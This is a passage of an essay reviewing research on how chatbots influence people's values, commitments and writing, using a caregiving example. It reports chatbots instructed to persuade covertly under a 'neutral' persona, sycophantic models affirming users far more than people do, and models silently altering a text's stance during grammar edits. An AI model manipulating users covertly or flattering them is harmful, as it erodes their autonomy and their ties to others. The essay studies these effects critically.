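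However, a system can be skilled at moral reasoning without being committed to acting on it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* proposes a test that comes closer to measuring commitment. It characterises a commitment's strength by the constraints under which a system stops using its resources optimally. Roughly, a strong commitment is one that the system keeps even when doing so takes a lot of resources. Engineers could look for such commitments in a machine and try to build them in. An assistant that kept checking a pharmacy's stock after the task had begun to take a lot of resources would pass this test to some degree.

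Rousse would still say that the assistant doesn't "give a damn", in Haugeland's phrase, because it has nothing to lose by being wrong. This seems right about current systems, but it is less clear that it matters to someone who only wants the prescription to arrive, since reliability would be enough for that. Caring would matter when the agreed task stopped serving its purpose, for example if the doctor had changed the medicine and the assistant kept ordering the old one. A friend who cared about Ines's father would probably notice the mistake, but a competent system might too, so even here the disagreement is partly about what competence can achieve without caring.

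In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a post from July 2026, Rousse describes today's systems as able to work out how to reach a goal but indifferent to why it is worth reaching. But he also quotes a warning from his friend Blake Elias that a machine with a real capacity for care might not care about people or the things they care about. An indifferent assistant at least has no projects of its own that it might try to win Ines over to, though it can still affect her projects.

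### How seeming to care can be enough

Things that care about nothing often influence people. A clock on an office wall makes people hurry, and the norms of "the anyone" affect how often Ines visits her father, although nobody in particular holds her to them. Whether a chatbot asserts or only "quasi-asserts" may also make little difference to the listener. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that models don't assert, because they don't care about getting things right for others. But it also discusses the good objection that a computer's airport announcement can tell a traveller about a gate change just as well as an employee's can.

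Unlike the clock and the loudspeaker, a chatbot can appear concerned. Suppose it writes to Ines, "You've been carrying this alone for a long time." Coming from a friend, those words would be evidence, because they would mean that someone who had watched her for months thought she was worn out. The chatbot has only her account, and might write much the same to anyone who described similar evenings. If Ines still takes the sentence as she would from a friend, it can change how she sees her situation, whether or not the chatbot is concerned about her.

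She needn't believe that the chatbot has feelings for this to happen. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes talking with a chatbot as make-believe with a prop, like children pretending that a cardboard box is a fire engine. On this view, the chatbot's outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", and people can still learn about the real world from them. Other fictionalists have extended the idea to feelings. They argue that people usually don't consciously decide to pretend. They simply act as if the machine were a person, for example by thanking a supermarket checkout or wishing a chatbot good night, and the feelings that result are real, as they are when someone cries at a film.

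These fictionalists also suggest that people become more attached to a chatbot the more they imagine it having a life between conversations, as viewers might imagine what sitcom characters do between episodes. Memory encourages this, because a chatbot that asks on Thursday how Wednesday's hospital appointment went can seem to have been waiting for news. So although memory brings a system slightly closer to meeting Rousse's first condition, it may do much more for the appearance of commitment than for commitment itself.

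Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot like a calculator, though there seem to be real differences in what the two can do. The comparison to play also has a problem, since children don't take the cardboard engine to a real fire, but Ines might change her father's care because of what the chatbot wrote. She may regard the chatbot's friendship as make-believe and still take its advice literally. If so, fictionalism gives little reassurance about influence, because advice from a companion she knows is fictional can still affect what she does.

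Rousse argues in a May 2026 talk, *Machine Consciousness and Moral Vertigo*, that AI systems needn't be conscious to unsettle people's moral intuitions, because people will treat them as if they were. *Can AIs Care About Us, and Should We Care About Them?* likewise considers people's tendency to project personhood onto machines more pressing than what the machines are like inside. Rousse also predicts that the more conscious AI seems, the more it will influence people. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and it can't be the whole explanation, since drivers follow even a satnav's wrong directions without believing it has an inner life. Seeming to care probably matters most for advice that people would normally take only from someone who knew them.

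### When only one party can be held to its word

Suppose Ines tells the chatbot that she will call her father every Sunday, and every Monday it asks whether she did. She may keep calling partly because she would be embarrassed to report that she hadn't. She is answerable to the chatbot, or feels that she is. The arrangement could help her and her father a lot, as a diary or a running app helps other people.

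If a chatbot tells a user that it will always be there, the user has no way of holding it to that, and its developer can change it overnight. In 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic features, and many users described the change as the loss of a partner. They had built habits around something that had seemed committed to them. The company, unlike the chatbot, could have made them a promise, but it had its own reasons for the change.

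This imbalance also lets a chatbot give advice without bearing the consequences. If Ines's brother tells her to put their father in a home, he will have to face their father at Christmas and perhaps pay half the fees. This gives him a reason to think before he speaks, and it shows Ines how seriously he means it. The chatbot can recommend the same thing and reverse itself a minute later if she objects, while she has to live with whatever she did in between. Advice columnists and strangers on the internet are nearly as safe from the consequences, but they rarely answer every evening or remember the father's name.

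Some people will want a listener who has no claims on them. Ines can tell a chatbot that she sometimes wishes it were all over, and it won't hold the remark against her at her father's funeral. This may let her admit something she needs to think about. The difficulty comes if she also decides what to do during that conversation. Her brother could object that she had promised him the weekdays, and her father could say that he would rather have one long visit than five short ones. The chatbot can mention such objections but can't make them on its own behalf, and her brother and father don't know that the conversation took place.

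## Conversation: measured changes in values after talking with AI

Most experiments on talking with AI have measured people's opinions on a particular issue, such as government defence spending. In 2026 two research groups tried to measure something closer to values. One found that a conversation with a chatbot shifted people's priorities, but only for minutes. The other reported a change in moral judgments that lasted at least two weeks.

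### A chatbot that made no recommendation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise three strangers, whose dilemmas came from real Reddit posts. One stranger had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but had a partner who liked the city where they lived. An 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but had signed a lease two hours away.

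Participants handled their first and last dilemmas alone. Before advising on the middle one, 150 of them talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations in the dilemma. This text merged answers from the same three models and appeared under the same "Thinking partner" label as the chatbots. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas, so each dilemma came in the middle for some participants.

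The chatbots had instructions to help participants reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values. Every conversation began with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing, so a chatbot couldn't start by agreeing with the participant's existing view. Participants could move on after sending five messages or after ten minutes.

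After each piece of advice, participants compared themselves with 19 of the people described in a revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 6 and with a different 19 each time. The researchers subtracted each participant's average as usual and combined the results into one score:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

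The two personal groups of values are openness to change, which covers independence and new experience, and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and the wider world. The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about the two personal groups. A positive score means that someone values personal interests more than relations with others.

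All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversation, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more among people who talked with ChatGPT than among those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which was measured with only three questions per round. The change was about as large as if every participant had answered one of those questions 1.5 to 2 points higher.

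After the conversation, participants rated the descriptions as a whole as more like themselves, but their raw ratings for self-transcendence barely changed. Self-transcendence therefore fell relative to their average rating, even though participants didn't report caring much less about others.

By the next dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the shrinkage occurred because the control group's personal focus kept rising slightly through the session. The rest occurred because the other participants moved back towards where they had started.

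One difference appeared only in the final round, when nobody used AI. Participants who had earlier talked with a chatbot came to differ less from one another than the control group did in how strongly they favored some values over others. They didn't become more alike in which values they put first. The researchers have no clear explanation for why the difference appeared only then.

Participants also used words and ideas from their own conversation in the advice they wrote. But the researchers didn't score which way the advice leaned, so it is unknown whether people who now rated achievement higher were more likely to tell the 23-year-old to move out.

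Participants rated all three chatbots favourably, and these ratings didn't predict whose priorities would shift, so there is little sign that participants could have spotted the influence by judging the chatbot. This is only indirect evidence about awareness, since rating a chatbot's intelligence or honesty doesn't show what people noticed about themselves.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

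Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a much more targeted method. Their 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and about 23 years old on average, read eight one-line descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved, chatted with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the behaviour again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight events once more.

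In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change the participant's judgment. It received her rating in advance, with instructions to make her more lenient if the rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The instructions described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing. It was to use mostly questions and comparisons. To encourage leniency, it was to bring up considerations such as the pressure on the wrongdoer and the chance of putting matters right. To encourage strictness, it was to bring up foreseeable harm and the people affected. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

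When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the chat and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the returning participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings in the cats-and-dogs rounds hardly changed, going from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38.

Teng and colleagues report very large standardised effects, from about 0.7 to more than 2 standard deviations. These make the shifts look bigger than they are, because sorting the ratings into those above and below 5 leaves little spread within each group, and a standardised effect grows as the spread shrinks. The push towards leniency moved people by about half a point on a nine-point scale. They also write in the abstract that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings wasn't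 statistically significant.

A more serious problem is regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one two weeks later, even if nobody has talked to her about it. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this drift would look like persuasion. The researchers checked for it by also splitting the cats-and-dogs ratings into high and low. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings that the chatbot had targeted moved, so the short-term effect is probably real.

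The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the targeted ratings held steady while the high ratings from the cats-and-dogs control rounds fell, closing part of the gap between the two. Teng and colleagues take this as support for lasting persuasion because the targeted ratings didn't change. But they don't report the most informative comparison, which is between the full change in the targeted ratings, from before the chat to two weeks later, and the change in equally high control ratings over the same period. A lasting shift is still plausible, but the paper's title states it too confidently.

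The chatbot had much less effect on the punishment participants wanted. Their views shifted modestly right after the conversation, but on the overall measure the shift was gone two weeks later. Participants who came to judge the manager less harshly didn't reliably want him to get a lighter punishment.

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still enjoy the conversation. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

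### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

The results may differ because ordinary chatbots have only a brief influence while persuasive ones have a lasting influence, but the two studies also used different questions at follow-up.

Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and asked about their general priorities, while Teng and colleagues asked people to rate the same eight events again. Someone who has decided that the manager was under pressure from his family can remember that two weeks later without having become a more lenient person. Despite its title, Teng and colleagues' paper measured opinions about particular cases, which are much more specific than values in Schwartz's sense. It would have come closer to measuring values if participants had also judged events they hadn't discussed. People in the American study may well have kept whatever opinion they formed about the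 23-year-old's lease, but the researchers didn't ask them about it again.

General values are also harder to change in ten minutes than an opinion about a manager in a one-line story. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent. The timing fits earlier research, which found that recently used ideas affect the next judgment and then lose their influence.

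Teng and colleagues' control group chatted about cats and didn't discuss the event at all, so any serious conversation about the manager, even with a friend who had no view, might have produced some of the change they found. The American control group read an AI-written text about the same dilemma, which is a stricter test because it removes any effect of reading such a text. The American shift might have looked bigger if the control group had chatted about pets instead.

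Both results could be true of the same person. An hour after talking to a chatbot, Ines might rank family and achievement as she always has. Two weeks later, she might still think skipping Tuesdays is reasonable, because she discussed that particular question with the chatbot, and her father would notice only that change.

Both papers also cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello and colleagues, who found that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal has since flagged the study, and a reanalysis is under review. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions will change. Research on political opinions is stronger evidence that a short conversation can have lasting effects.

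### Political persuasion, for scale

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive off-the-shelf version of GPT-4o tested moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

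These shifts are larger than those in the value studies, and they were measured in far more people. Half a point on the Hong Kong scale is about 6% of its length, and the American shift was 3% to 4% of its score's possible range. The comparison is rough, because a point of agreement with a tax policy doesn't mean the same as a point of concern for achievement. Still, it suggests that a chatbot trying to persuade people on a specific question can move them further than a neutral one moves their general priorities.

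In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They were also over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The donations show that a conversation can change what people do with their money as well as the opinions they report.

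### Sycophancy and the willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot's agreement affects someone's willingness to repair a conflict, for instance by apologising or changing how they behave. This comes closer to measuring commitment to particular people than a charity donation does, since a donation is a single act towards strangers.

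Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that took one of these two attitudes. The researchers steered people towards fairly minor conflicts where it wasn't clear who was at fault, to protect them from distress and leave them room to change their minds.

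In the imagined conflicts, willingness to make repairs was 28% and 21% lower after the affirming reply than after the disapproving one. In the real conflicts it was 10% lower, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who talked with the affirming chatbot about a real conflict also rated themselves 25% more in the right. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after affirmation. The letters are probably the best evidence in the study because people wrote them in their own words, but the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

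One experiment also varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI system had written the reply. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the answer as lower in quality, but the affirming reply reduced their willingness to apologise just as much.

The study had no neutral chatbot, so its results are easy to over-read. If Ines quarrels with her brother and an affirming chatbot leaves her less willing to apologise than a critical one would, the affirming chatbot may have reduced her willingness or the critical one may have increased it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. This makes neutrality hard to test and suggests that a chatbot that merely helps with a plan may seem to endorse it.

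The researchers also tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who questioned whether highly rated online comments and expert answers were the right human comparison. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Meng's objection applies to the estimate of how sycophantic the models are compared with people, but not to the experiments on apologising, which compare two kinds of AI reply.

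### How a conversation might change someone

A chatbot could influence someone by agreeing with her, by framing the issue in terms of certain values, by raising some considerations and leaving out others, or by giving her good reasons. Some of these are much more worrying than others, and most of the experiments don't separate them.

Agreement can't explain the Hong Kong result, since that chatbot always pushed against the participant's rating. It is the natural explanation for the results on apologising, but in an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming replies also mentioned the other person, and considered that person's perspective, less often than the disapproving ones did. Ines might become less willing to apologise because a chatbot tells her she was right, or because it never brings up how the weekends affected her brother. Researchers could separate the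 two explanations by testing a chatbot that takes her side but also describes his situation fully.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of framing. They asked 336 Americans whether the country should spend more or less on defence, before and after a chat with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate budget facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. Preferences moved in the direction of the framing. However, a third of the conservatives given the chatbot that favoured cuts became firmer in their original view, as did more than half of the liberals given the one that favoured increases. Appealing to values that people don't share can evidently alienate them.

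The study doesn't isolate framing completely, because the chatbot that favoured cuts talked about spending the money on schools and healthcare, which adds a consideration as well as framing the budget. Also, 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or didn't finish enough of the conversation, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to listen to a chatbot.

The political studies suggest that the amount of information an AI provides helps explain its persuasiveness. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument in moral terms was less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to information about the person added less than one point. The 2026 experiments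 support this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so this result doesn't show that people were responding to good reasons. Someone who changes her mind after hearing twenty factual claims has in a sense responded to evidence, but some of that evidence may be false. Researchers could test whether the reasons persuade on their merits by varying the quality of the arguments while keeping the number of claims the same. They could also correct the false claims afterwards and see whose views change back.

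The Hong Kong study doesn't settle whether the merits of the chatbot's arguments changed people's minds. The same chatbot made people stricter about some events and more lenient about others, which could mean the merits mattered little. But it always moved people towards the middle of the scale, where a thoughtful person might end up after considering something she had overlooked, such as a reason to give the manager's relative a second chance. A better test would take people with the same starting opinion and push half towards strictness and half towards leniency. The researchers did this only for ratings of exactly 5, and they don't report those results separately.

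The shift towards personal focus in the American study is the hardest to explain, because nobody told the chatbots to produce it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that models from all three companies reflect the outlook of Western, individualistic societies and give more attention to personal ambitions. Earlier studies have found this leaning in models' writing. But the fixed text came from the same models and didn't produce the shift, so reading AI-written considerations wasn't enough to cause it. That text only restated what was already in the dilemma, whereas a live chatbot could add new considerations. The researchers didn't count how often each conversation turned to ambition and how often to duty, which would help explain the shift.

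The study can't rule out two simpler explanations. People who talked with a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on that round than those who read the text, so they may just have thought about the dilemma more. Or perhaps they felt flattered that an attentive partner kept asking for their opinion, and people who feel capable rate achievement higher. Participants' reuse of the chatbot's words, another possible cause, didn't explain whose values shifted.

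### From a questionnaire to a kept promise

People in experiments often guess what the researchers hope to find and give the answers that seem wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. In Hong Kong, participants judged the manager before and after a five-minute discussion about him or her, so anyone could guess that the researchers were interested in a change. The control rounds don't remove this problem, because a chat about cats gives no such hint. As a precaution, the researchers used an experimenter who couldn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, which probably reduced the pressure to make a good impression.

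The American study is less vulnerable. The researchers told participants that it was about giving advice and assessing AI, and every group answered the same questionnaires at the same points. Few people probably guessed that they were supposed to become more interested in achievement. Politeness is also an unlikely explanation for the donations, since people had to give up money.

Even honest answers can mislead, because someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a stranger's promotion may rate a description of an ambitious person higher simply because it seems more familiar. The temporary shift may therefore reflect only what was on participants' minds. Rahman and colleagues partly accept this, saying that they measured the priorities active during a judgment and leaving open how those priorities affect behaviour.

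A values questionnaire also can't detect the fading of a particular concern, such as Ines's for her father. And researchers can't assume that a change in one answer will spread to others. People's answers about how bad an act was changed, but the effect on how much punishment they thought it deserved was weak and unreliable, even though these are closely related questions about the same event.

Willingness to apologise is closer to a commitment because it involves a particular person who has a claim on the participant, but it is still an intention. Cheng and colleagues measured it minutes after the conversation and didn't report whether anyone later apologised. People often mean to apologise and then put it off, and some who feel certain they are right get in touch anyway because they miss the other person.

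A conversation can also affect what someone does without changing their later questionnaire scores. Suppose one makes Ines a little more interested in her career for ten minutes, and in that time she messages her brother to end their care arrangement. By supper her values are back to normal and a questionnaire would show no change, but her brother has already started looking for a paid carer.

To measure an effect on commitment, researchers would have to start with people who had already promised something to someone, such as a weekly visit or a share of the childcare. They could give half of them a chatbot to talk to for several months and then compare how often the two groups kept their promises. They should also ask the people who were promised these things whether anything had changed, since they may notice before the participants do.

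## Supplied wording: how AI drafts and images shape the concerns people express

A chatbot drafted the message in which Ines ended the care arrangement with her brother. When she asked for the draft, she may have known only that something about the weekdays was wrong. She could have been tired, lonely, or angry that her brother had the easier share. The chatbot wrote that she needed to set some boundaries. She thought that sounded right and sent the message.

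### Finding words for a vague concern

The philosopher Charles Taylor uses the word "articulation" for putting a vague concern like this into words, and argues that it partly forms the concern, whereas calling a table brown does not change the table. If Ines decides that she is angry with her brother, she will probably start to remember the weekends he cancelled, and her unease will become more clearly anger. If she decides that she is grieving for her father as he used to be, the same evenings will look different, and changing the rota will no longer seem like the answer.

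Taylor thinks an articulation can also be wrong. Ines may tell herself that she is only tired, take a week's holiday and dread Tuesdays just as much when she comes back. She then has to look for better words.

Miranda Fricker, a British philosopher, describes what can happen when nobody has a name for an experience. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a senior scientist kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could say only that she had left for personal reasons, and the authorities turned her down. She then met other women with similar stories. Activists considered calling their shared experience "sexual intimidation" or "sexual coercion" before they settled on "sexual harassment". Once the phrase existed, women could recognise their own experience in it and organise against the people responsible.

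Rousse takes up this example and treats articulation as a skill that people keep only by practising it. If people let AI draft their messages and arguments, he warns, they "sever the fecund movement from inarticulate concern to genuine commitment". If Ines's brother asks which boundaries she has in mind, for example, she may find that she doesn't know, because she never had to work it out.

But Wood needed some help. A chatbot given her story today would identify the problem at once and could tell her how to complain. People who write in a second language, or who freeze when they have to write to an official, may get a concern across only because they started from a draft. A chatbot can also ask a good question that leaves the wording to the person. If it asked Ines whether she dreads the visits or the drive home, she would have to find the answer herself. Rousse accepts this kind of help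 and wants designers to aim for it.

Such help works best when other people have already named the experience. Language models learn from existing writing, so one trained on the newspapers of 1970 would probably have described Wood's experience as flirting, or helped her phrase "personal reasons" more politely. It might also have produced the word "harassment", but somebody would still have had to recognise that the word fitted what had happened to her.

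### Drafts that writers prefer to their own words

Some evidence suggests that people find their views better expressed in an AI draft than in their own writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults about three political proposals each. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph. Participants edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose whether they would rather use it or their own to explain their view to someone.

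Participants preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves. They had already written a full paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to avoid writing.

Other results give some reason to doubt these answers. Participants left the AI's paragraph unedited 77% of the time. Most still preferred the AI's paragraph when the model had received only a number and had to make up the reasons. Someone who reads a good argument for a view she holds may feel that it is what she meant all along. The study can't distinguish this from real recognition, because the researchers didn't measure whether participants' opinions had changed.

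Participants also approved paragraphs that misrepresented them by their own standards. Most said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, but readers who knew nothing about the AI rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up study, warning people that AI tends to have this effect didn't change how often they edited the text or which version they preferred. Selecting drafts that stayed closer to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of choices favouring the AI version fell from 59% to 49%.

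The study covered political paragraphs, and letters between relatives may work differently. If they don't, Ines's draft would also affect her brother. She may have half hoped that he would argue with her. If the draft makes her sound certain, he could take the matter as settled, and she would then have to act as certain as the draft made her sound.

### Experiments with opinionated suggestions

Supplied wording can also affect what the writer believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using GPT-3, a now very old model. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw a suggested continuation whenever they stopped typing for about a second and a half, and could accept it word by word. The researchers had instructed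 the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, without telling participants.

People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the favourable assistant's users said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts in opinion were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations each way. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

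This experiment covered a single topic, and the researchers didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in two further experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, and an assistant that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions changed less, so new information can't account for the whole effect.

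Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. This is fairly strong evidence, because people who refuse suggestions probably disagree with them, which would tend to hide an effect.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking. Those who wrote with the AI assistant moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

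Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting it. The suggested arguments may also be the ones that come to mind when people answer the survey. If people do infer their views from their own writing, Taylor is right that putting a view into words helps to form it, even when a machine supplies some of the words.

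For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. When people paused to think, they ended up checking whether they agreed with a suggestion instead. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but took up the assistant's points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion.

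Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so much of the time they saved on typing probably went into reading suggestions. People who saw a suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing about it in their own words. That figure may overstate the assistant's influence, because the assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying.

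All three papers share authors, and one reuses another's data, so they aren't independent replications. They also used assistants with a deliberately strong slant and measured opinions soon after participants finished writing, so they don't show how much a milder slant would shift opinions or how long the effect lasts.

Warnings about AI work in some settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people making medical decisions followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. Warnings may help there because people can look out for a wrong medical recommendation. Many of the suggestions about social media were reasonable individually, and the bias lay in which ones appeared, so checking each one would not reveal the arguments that were missing.

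Changing the order of work may therefore help more than a warning. *Borrowed or kept?* describes an experiment in which some participants had to write down their own position and a short outline before they could open the AI panel. Ines could similarly write three lines to her brother before asking for a draft. However, the study concerns how well people reason afterwards without AI, not whether a position is really theirs.

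### How writing and speech become more alike

When millions of people use similar assistants, their writing may also become more alike. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers' impressions of the writers varied less for the AI versions than for the writers' own paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures. This is partly benign, because AI helped most when people's own writing made them seem unsure and helped little when they already seemed confident.

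Other effects are less welcome. In a study of Indian and American writers, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) found that AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. This kind of convergence requires much more change from Indian writers than from American ones.

The changes may carry over into speech. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a study by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. That trend alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the change, since words come into fashion for many reasons, but they also found that people picked up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure.

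In a 2026 review, Sourati and colleagues argue that language models make both people's expression and their thought more alike. The evidence for the effect on thought is weaker. For example, Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas led people to write stories that were rated more creative but resembled one another more, yet people who write similar stories may still think quite differently.

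Assistants can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models edit 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The meaning shifted considerably even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model asked to correct the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and turned the objection to the cars into a case for waiting until the country could introduce them efficiently.

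Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But these participants chose to rely on AI, and people without a firm view may be most willing to let AI write for them. The result seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes writers sound more extreme. This may be because the models in the British study always received the writer's position, whereas someone writing about money could ask for an essay without stating one.

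On some subjects, models mostly shift the posts they rewrite in one direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the position of 15% of human-written posts that rejected climate change but under 1% of those that acknowledged it. For a smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, the figures were 50% and 3%. Software classified the posts, so some of these reversals may be classification errors. Posts changed to acknowledge climate change misstate what their writers believed, though many readers would prefer them because they are closer to the science.

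### New words and new concerns

People can change their vocabulary without changing what concerns them. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish several levels of language change, from single words, stock phrases and ways of framing an argument to the distinctions people draw and the conclusions they think follow. Changes at the deeper levels matter more but are harder to prove.

Someone who starts saying "delve" probably cares about the same things as before. Ines could pick up "boundaries" from a chatbot and still visit her father every evening. The phrase "caregiver burden" is more likely to affect her, because calling care a burden implies that it should be lightened. Finding out whether her concern had changed would require checking whether she now noticed different things about him or treated him differently.

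Word counts can't show this, and the co-writing experiments measured opinions on public issues. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment that comes closer because it looked at how people regarded a particular person. The researchers used AI writing suggestions to counter stereotypes about women at work. But when the wording presented a job candidate as assertive, people were less likely to say they would enjoy working with her. This fits a well-known penalty for women who depart from expectations. The suggested wording apparently affected how people saw her, though not only as the researchers intended.

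### Which lives seem possible

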